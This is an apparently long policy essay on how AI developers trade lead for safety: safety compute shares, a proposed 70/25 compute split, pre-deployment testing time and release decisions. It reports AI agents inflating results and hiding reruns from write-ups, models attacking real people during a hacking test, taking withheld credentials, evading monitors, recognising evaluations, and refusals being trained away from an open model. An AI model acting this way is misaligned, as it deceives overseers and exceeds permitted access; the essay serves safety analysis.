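OpenAI's pledge would have shrunk in importance even if the company had kept it, because it was a share of the compute secured by a fixed date. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20 percent of today's compute will be less than 7 percent of the total in a year and less than 1 percent in three. A promise meant to last has to be a share of current compute, measured over a stated period.

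In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. Research driven by AI used about 12 percent.

One week is a small sample, and it came before Anthropic's summer pause and its transfer of staff to safety projects in November, so the current share could be much higher. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, and that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

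The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how a company might report all its compute. Research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent, other research takes 4 percent, classifiers that detect misuse by customers take another 4 percent, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. This company could truthfully report its safety share as 4 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute, or, if it counted the classifiers, 8 percent of all compute. If Anthropic's split is similar, its 6 percent is about 4 percent of all its compute.

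### What a larger share costs in lead

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how fast a developer's algorithms and other software improve:

pace of research ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI agents as well as people. The equation is based on the idea that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and that chips are of little use without researchers to decide what to run. Doubling compute alone speeds up research by about 37 percent, while doubling both compute and labour doubles the pace.

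Suppose a developer raises the share of its research compute used for safety from 6 to 25 percent and moves no staff. The share left for capability research falls by a fifth, from 94 to 75 percent, and progress slows by about 10 percent. Over a year, the developer loses 1.2 months of its lead over a follower working at full pace. If it also moves a fifth of its capability researchers to safety, progress slows by 20 percent and it loses 2.4 months.

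Safety research would speed up much more than capability research would slow down, because it starts from such a small base. About four times the compute would make it nearly twice as fast with the same staff, and about four times as fast with four times the staff. Nobody has measured whether alignment research follows this equation, and the gain would be smaller where research is limited by ideas. Still, for a developer several months ahead, several times as much safety research seems worth losing one or two months of lead a year.

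### When alignment work makes models more capable

The main difficulty with any safety share is that much alignment work also makes models more capable. Work on dishonesty in AI research agents is an example. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a better training method. The agents inflated their results, so people had to check each one. An alignment team that got agents to report their results honestly would make them safer, but also much more useful to the people building the next model, who could trust their reports.

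A monitor that catches cheating during reinforcement learning also makes the model more capable, because the model has to learn the task once cheating no longer earns a high score. Research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one should help people stay in control of systems that outperform them, but it can also provide training scores for tasks that no person can mark reliably. More generally, customers want models that do what they ask. Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* suggests asking whether commercial success alone would justify a supposedly public-spirited decision. It usually would justify making models behave as users intend, and that work may still be inadequate for the worst risks.

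Safety work that also improves the next model helps a developer recover some of the lead it gave up to do that work. But it brings a more dangerous model closer and leaves less time to prepare for it. This overlap also makes it hard for outsiders to interpret the share of compute and staff a company reports devoting to safety, since the company can relabel ordinary product work as safety work and report a large increase.

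One reply is that some overlap is worth accepting. Agents that report their results honestly might justify a slightly faster race, because they would make every later safety experiment more reliable.

A developer would pay to make its agents honest even if it didn't care about safety, because honest agents are a better product. A developer that gives up some of its lead for safety does the most good by moving compute and staff to work with no commercial return, such as looking for hidden goals in a model that already sells well, or testing whether a monitor still works when a model is trying to fool it.

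Rules about compute need a definition of capability work that companies cannot manipulate. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend the same bias. They consider it much less harmful to count a harmless project as capability work than to let a project that speeds up AI progress escape the limit. They also want a definition that still works if companies relabel projects, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. They note that counting everything a company does as capability work would meet all these conditions, but they reject that option because it would leave no exempt compute for safety research and no reason to give outsiders access to the models.

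A broad definition of capability work would force projects that improve both safety and capabilities to compete for a limited capability budget. An honesty project, for example, would compete with a new training run and often lose. Safety teams would drift towards work that clearly isn't product development, and neglect some of the most useful alignment research.

### The 70/25 proposal

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed another way around the problem as part of its ideas for American regulation. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves about 5 percent for work on capabilities, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with both. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. In its modelling, the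 group applies these limits once AI fully automates software engineering.

The group assumes that the 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of capability compute, for an effective total of 10 percent. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restrictions, capability work takes 66 percent of compute, including customer data that the company trains on. Greenblatt's equation implies that a cut from 66 to 10 percent would slow software progress to about 43 percent of full pace if research labour stayed the same. But agents would be doing much of the research by then and would have to run on the same small compute allowance. If labour shrank as much as compute, the pace would fall to 15 percent. At these paces, a six-month lead would last between seven and ten and a half months against a follower at full pace. It could last longer against China, whose developers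 would have less to copy.

A company that decided for itself what counted as safety research could easily abuse the 25 percent, and a regulator would know far less than the company about the purpose of each project. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to avoid having either of them decide. Instead, the company would have to publish the results of all work run on its safety compute and, by default, the code. If it used that compute to find a faster way to train models, it would pay for all the research and its competitors would get the method for free. It would do better to use the compute for safety research, which it has less reason to keep secret. An auditor would only have to check that the company had published the work.

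This incentive has gaps. A company can use a discovery before publishing it, and even a few weeks matter when American rivals are so close together. Publication also helps followers abroad, who would not be under the same rule. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee argues for publishing all AI research but concedes that this would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and a large part of the American lead over China. Publishing only the safety work would give away much less. It would also help if the leader fell behind, because the new leader would already have the old one's safety methods, though it might not use them.

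Having to publish could also make safety research less relevant to the newest models. A company won't want to use its secret training code and newest algorithms in experiments it must publish, so its safety researchers could end up studying older or simpler models, and their results may not carry over. If a method had a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models, one that worked on a model three generations old would have only a 42 percent chance of working on the newest.

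To limit this problem, the AI Futures Project would let companies hold back some code, for example if it revealed a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. Each exception makes the research more relevant but also makes capability work easier to hide, and the group admits that it does not know the right balance. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules were working. It expects a pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent to bring the greatest direct benefit of all its proposals. A company that already spends around 4 percent of its compute on safety would hardly have to increase that amount to meet a 5 percent minimum, but it would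 now have to publish the work.

The group also takes seriously an alternative that doesn't require publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The minimum would depend on that estimate. This would let researchers work on the newest models, but it would bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

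Another weakness of a fixed split, as the AI Futures Project itself points out, is that it gains most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when time is worth less than it will be later. The figures also suit a rule that binds all the leading companies, because a single developer that cut its capability work to 5 percent would soon lose first place to a domestic rival. A single developer could more realistically raise its safety share to a quarter of research compute, which would use up one or two months of its lead each year.

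### Building up beforehand

A developer that expects to need a lot of safety research later has reason to start expanding it early, because jumping from 2 percent of its compute and staff to 50 percent when the danger is close would be chaotic. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety. If it expanded that group to 500 overnight, each experienced safety researcher would have 24 newcomers to train. Each would have only four if the company had first built the group up to 100.

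The staff who moved to alignment research would be good engineers who know the company's training systems, so they could help with security and monitoring right away. They would know less about which alignment questions matter and which methods have already failed. Many would have joined the company to build the most capable models, so some might keep doing that work under another name or leave for a start-up. The company would also lack experiments ready to run, so its newly freed chips could sit idle or go back to capability research.

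A sensible plan would be to put more than 10 percent of staff and compute into alignment research well before the company expects to pause, and to keep an up-to-date list of the projects and people that would move next. Raising both shares from 2 to 10 percent slows capability research by about 8 percent, or one month of lead a year. Much of that month is well spent even if the emergency never comes, because the research is useful anyway. Visible preparation also gives outsiders more reason to believe that the company will pause.

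Some critics doubt that a frontier company is the right place for alignment research. Its staff have spent years trying to move fast, and they stand to become very rich if development resumes early. A long pause would also give outside researchers time to catch up with the current models and study them independently, which is a good reason to give them compute and access. However, a pause of a few weeks or months would end before most of them were ready, while the company's own researchers would already know the newest models. If the slowdown can last only as long as the company's lead, its own researchers will have to do most of the work.

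Cold Takes also says that companies should decide in advance how they would use AI systems able to do most of what people can. These systems could work on safety research or on better algorithms for still more powerful systems. The same chips could run either, and commercial pressure would favour the work on algorithms.

### Whether AI agents can do the research

If agents could do research on their own, a developer could increase its alignment research just by giving them more chips. It would need far fewer trained people, and the sudden jump to 50 percent would be much easier. Two tests from 2026 suggest that agents could not yet do research on their own.

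Owen and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training technique (a way of improving a model after pretraining) that would beat a strong existing method. They compared the results with a recent technique invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique.

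On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

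Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. So the agents struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once it was known. The test covered only one technique. Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

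In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a more open task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chip time, to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

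The agents' early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them based on results from small or artificial datasets. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the markers knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Even so, the unspent budget means that more compute would not have helped these agents.

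Evidence from inside a company looks quite different. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half because Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive.

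The findings are compatible, because the tests left agents to run whole projects, while Anthropic's researchers work alongside agents. At the leading companies, agents write code and run experiments, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* from November 2026. Each researcher therefore gets more done, but the number of good researchers still limits progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis's team, explains why such limits matter so much. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the old speed, the project would go only about twice as fast.

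Agents do best at alignment problems that can be scored. Anthropic gave its agents one such problem, using a small, weak model to train a stronger one. It chose models small enough to train in under two hours, so the agents could try many ideas and quickly see which worked. Kirgis and colleagues list a study of this problem in which agents outperformed humans, though the human comparison was limited.

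Much of the alignment research that a developer most needs can't be scored quickly, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims or whether a safeguard will hold for the next generation. Agents that overstate their results are especially dangerous here, since a false report that a model is safe could lead a company to use it. Capability research has many more benchmarks, so agents will probably speed it up more than they speed up alignment research. If a developer keeps safety's share of its resources constant as its agents improve, safety could fall further behind. The developer should raise that share over time and move experienced researchers along with the chips, because they are the ones who can tell when an agent's result is wrong.

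## Testing for longer before deployment

A developer still has to test each new model before deploying it, however good its alignment research is. OpenAI reportedly spent about six months testing GPT-4, while testers of later and more dangerous models have had a few weeks or days. More time lets testers find failures that a short test misses, and the developer need not lose any of its lead if the next training run goes ahead during testing. The extra time helps much less when the model can detect that it is being tested.

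### What testers check, and who they are

Testers measure how much harm a model could do, for example by hacking or by helping someone make a biological weapon. They often use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also put the model in situations where it might lie, cheat or take access that nobody gave it, to see how it behaves. Finally, they test how hard it is to get around the safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons.

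The developer does most of this testing itself and publishes the results in a system card, a long safety document that accompanies a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a study of the model's behaviour that produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts.

Outside evaluators usually do much less testing. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks to judge how much the model would speed up AI research. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment.

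Developers also decide who gets access and have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Government testing is voluntary. In September 2026, according to ITPro, Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, for Mythos 5.1. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

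### From months to days

The best-known figures on testing time come from a Financial Times report of April 2025. City AM's summary of it, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, says that testing took six months for GPT-4 but only days, sometimes less than a week, for newer models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and that people involved found the work less thorough. The newsletter MTS says GPT-4 was delayed by seven months.

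The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected later testing periods from system cards and evaluators' own reports. In one case, SecureBio, an organisation that tests for biological risks, had eight days.

| Model | Year | Testers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | safety testers generally | 6 months |
| o3 | 2025 | safety testers generally | days |
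| GPT-5 | 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The table probably exaggerates the decline. The GPT-4 figure covers all the testing before release, while most of the later figures cover only the time a single group had. Others tested GPT-5 at the same time as METR, including a Microsoft team that spent several weeks on several versions. Anthropic also tests its models throughout the later stages of training, so some of the testing is finished before outsiders get access.

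Developers also now release smaller updates more often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so a six-month test of either would have ended long after its replacement was due. That doesn't justify the short wait before the launch of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered a larger jump than most. It launched only six weeks after Anthropic first used it internally.

### What more time buys

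Attacks on safeguards show most clearly why short tests mislead. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested still had some weakness. A one-hour test would have found a jailbreak in the older model but not in the newer one. Another 40-fold increase would turn five hours into 200, or five weeks' work for one person.

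Testers also need time to draw out a model's full abilities. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks a tool or because the instructions were unclear, so testers study its failures, change the set-up and try again. Trials with human participants take even longer. Anthropic ran its biological trials for Mythos Preview on a version saved partway through training, because the trials would have taken too long if they had started only once the final version was ready. It then used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities. With a few more weeks, it could have run the trials on the model it launched.

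Testing an agent on a long task takes at least as long as the task itself. An agent that needs a week to finish a project can attempt it only twice in a row during a two-week test, which leaves no time to change the model and try again.

The time between the results and the release matters as much as the test itself. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. Six days might be enough to add a filter or delay the launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and repeat three weeks of tests.

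Extra weeks of testing don't help if the tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most concrete evaluations, so the company relied more on trends and staff opinions. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on software tasks depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its cheating. More runs would have made the score more precise but no easier to interpret. Better tests can take months to build, so a developer should start on them before it finishes training the model.

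Longer testing also means running a dangerous model for longer, often without its usual safeguards. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, in which testers had given it internet access. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

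### The arithmetic of rare failures

A clean test result leaves more room for failure than people tend to expect. The rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and one run doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* runs without any failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

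(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So *pn* is about 3, and the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day. Testers would need three million runs without a failure to lower that limit to one failure a day.

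Some failures developers worry about are very rare. In monitored internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and all of them involved earlier versions of the model. A test of 100,000 transcripts has less than a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million transcripts.

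The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July were also rare. The company found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 3,000 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including one.

Even this understates the problem, because the formula assumes that tests resemble real use. All the incidents happened in environments that one outside partner had built and accidentally left connected to the internet. Testers could have run millions of tests in a sealed environment without seeing this kind of failure.

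The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed some transcripts in which a model had internet access, including a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

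A developer can often get more runs by using more compute instead of more time. Three thousand eight-hour tasks would take one agent 24,000 hours, but 3,000 copies could finish them in a day, including time to check the results. Extra weeks are more useful for tasks that each take a long time, for work that people have to do, and for repeating the tests after a fix. Once the developer has retrained the model, clean runs on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, so the count of clean runs has to start again almost from zero.

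### When a model recognises the test

These calculations fail if the model behaves better in tests than in use. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also gave in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

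A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for a stronger effect, where a model treats the situation as a test and this influences an important choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is what outsiders most need to know.

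In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and might misbehave otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of 3,000 clean runs, only 120 runs are evidence of how it behaves when unsuspecting. The upper limit on its failure rate when unsuspecting is then 3/120, or 2.5 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. If it suspects a test in 43 percent of runs, 1,710 remain and the limit is just under 0.2 percent. Repeating the same tests for another month would lower these limits slowly, and not at all if the model had learned to recognise every test.

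A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also work out that it is in a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report, found that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening faster than expected.

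Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence, so a developer should take a failed test more seriously than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the conditions of UK AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

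Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by replaying real work. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview a week of prompts that its staff had sent to coding agents. Anthropic also ran tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation. Extra time is better spent developing methods like these than repeating tests that the model can already recognise.

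### Testing before internal use

Most testing periods end at public release, but a model can do damage as soon as staff connect it to the company's systems. It may be able to read private code, start training jobs or look for passwords. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Anthropic used to let staff use a version of a model once tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour test first, during which only a small group had access while a team ran about a dozen kinds of checks in parallel. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and other staff looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

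The test showed that the model sometimes made up steps it had not completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at doing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. But the test missed the worst behaviour, which appeared after the internal launch. Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In several, the model got hold of credentials that staff had deliberately kept from it. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website, which the user had not wanted.

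Anthropic said testers concentrated on blatant failures partly because the testing window was short. The automated tests also did a poor job of imitating very long sessions, and the model did a narrower range of work because only a few people had access. A second day would not have helped much with either problem, but a week or two might have, if the company had let a slightly larger group work with the model in isolated systems under close monitoring.

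The practice has since spread. OpenAI secured its development of GPT-6 Astra partly with a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. But these reviews can be much narrower than the tests before a release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests, although it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks.

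### Which tests cost lead

A developer's lead depends on what its best model can do, so testing before release barely reduces the lead if development continues. The company loses revenue while customers wait, but its staff may already be using the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that, during pre-release testing, the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

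Testing uses up lead when the developer won't start or continue the next training run until the results are in. OpenAI did this in August when it held back its largest RL run to gather more evidence of alignment. If half of a developer's normal progress continues during the wait, a four-week test shortens its lead over a follower moving at full pace by two weeks. Three such tests a year would shorten it by six weeks. Running the same tests alongside training would use some compute and staff but wouldn't delay anything.

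Withholding a model from staff also slows research a little, because they could have used it to work faster. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a 24-hour test delays progress by about five hours and a four-week test by less than six days.

If the developer runs the tests alongside training and they reveal a serious fault after four weeks, it may have to throw away all the training done in that time. With a one-in-five chance of this, it would lose about six days of lead on average, still much less than the two weeks it would lose by always waiting. If lost lead were the only consideration, the developer should rarely wait.

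The strongest reason to wait is that the model being tested may help build the next one by writing its training code or scoring its answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recognises that models used inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. A hidden fault might pass to the next model before tests on the current one are finished. A developer could lose less time by delaying only the work that relies on the new model, and using an older one for that work until the tests are complete.

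Catching problems during training uses less of a developer's lead than either option. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to score well on a measure of honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier version. In April, it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month to test them, and removed more than 10 percent of them until their problems had been fixed. The pause probably slowed work on the next models at least slightly.

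### Making the result count

A developer can easily lengthen a test without making it any more likely to affect the decision to deploy. The test is more than a formality if the developer decides beforehand which results would stop deployment, and then does not deploy if it gets those results.

Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. That is reasonable when a new model can make last year's tests useless. But a company can still set pass marks for each model shortly before testing begins, when it knows which tests it will run but not the scores.

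Unless a developer publishes the score at which a model would fail a test, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to failing. In one of Anthropic's biological trials, experts estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high the estimate would have had to be to change it.

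A numerical threshold can still leave too much room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Shortly before the company released Mythos 5.2, METR published an estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The estimate alone didn't settle the matter, because the policy also requires that the doubling could plausibly be due largely to AI. A better rule would have specified in advance what happens when the estimate's likely range includes the threshold.

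A cautious developer would also treat an inconclusive test result as a failure until it had run a better test, which is one of the best uses for extra time. In September, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on running online influence campaigns, and the model's score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but the company knew about at least the second before it saw the score.

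A warning is also useless if people dismiss it. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty RL environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in training too long. At the end of August, the company was still tightening its rules for dismissing a warning. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its longer tests could publish how often models fail them, how often someone overrules the results, and why.

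## Delaying or limiting public release

When tests show that a model is dangerous, or don't settle whether it is, the developer has to decide how widely to release it. Like testing before release, a delay uses up little or none of the developer's lead if development continues. It protects mainly against people outside the company, both attackers who would misuse the model and rivals who would copy it. Much of that protection ends once someone else releases an equally capable model.

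### Degrees of release

The strictest choice is never to release a model. An unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Fortune reported that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

A developer can instead run the model on its own servers and give access only to selected partners. A looser option is to release the model to everyone but restrict some of its abilities, for example with classifiers that block dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model. In a full hosted release, anyone can use all the model's abilities, subject to ordinary rules against misuse. Because the developer still runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model.

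The least strict choice is to publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own chips and modify it. If the developer later takes down the file, other people still have their copies. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to such a model after release or revoke access.

The original safeguards don't last either. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used additional RL to reward OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its capabilities stayed about the same.

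Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. After a developer withdraws a model, rivals can still use the answers they saved for distillation, and attackers can still exploit the software flaws they found with it.

### OpenAI's open models

According to MTS, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because of concerns over "malicious applications". It later published the weights, but did not publish another language model's weights until 2025.

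OpenAI planned to release that next model, gpt-oss, in June 2025. Altman first postponed it because of an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date. OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", Gizmodo (2025) reported. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company could not retire the model once it was released, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

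Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of chip time but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, using hacking puzzles and biology tasks that involved a web browser. The resulting model still performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for High capability. In biology, it was slightly ahead of the best open-weight models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) adds that three independent expert groups reviewed the method and that the company adopted many of their recommendations.

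This was a good reason to delay, because OpenAI had to answer the question before release or not at all. But the answer could go out of date, since attackers can apply better training methods to the same weights years later. OpenAI also put extra emphasis on how much danger gpt-oss would add beyond existing models, and by that standard, each open-weight release makes the next one easier to justify.

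### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It cited the model's large increase in capabilities as its reason for not making it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards for a wider release and try them first on a less dangerous model.

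On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Partners got Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, and everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some of the flagged requests were harmless, but Anthropic accepted these errors so that it could release the model sooner.

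On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. A week later, it considered its own safeguards good enough. Participants in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic may have finished work that was nearly complete, but it should explain what changed in that week.

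On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Amazon researchers had got Fable to disclose flaws in some code, which alarmed the White House, although an independent expert thought the findings unimportant. Government testers had reportedly examined Fable before its release.

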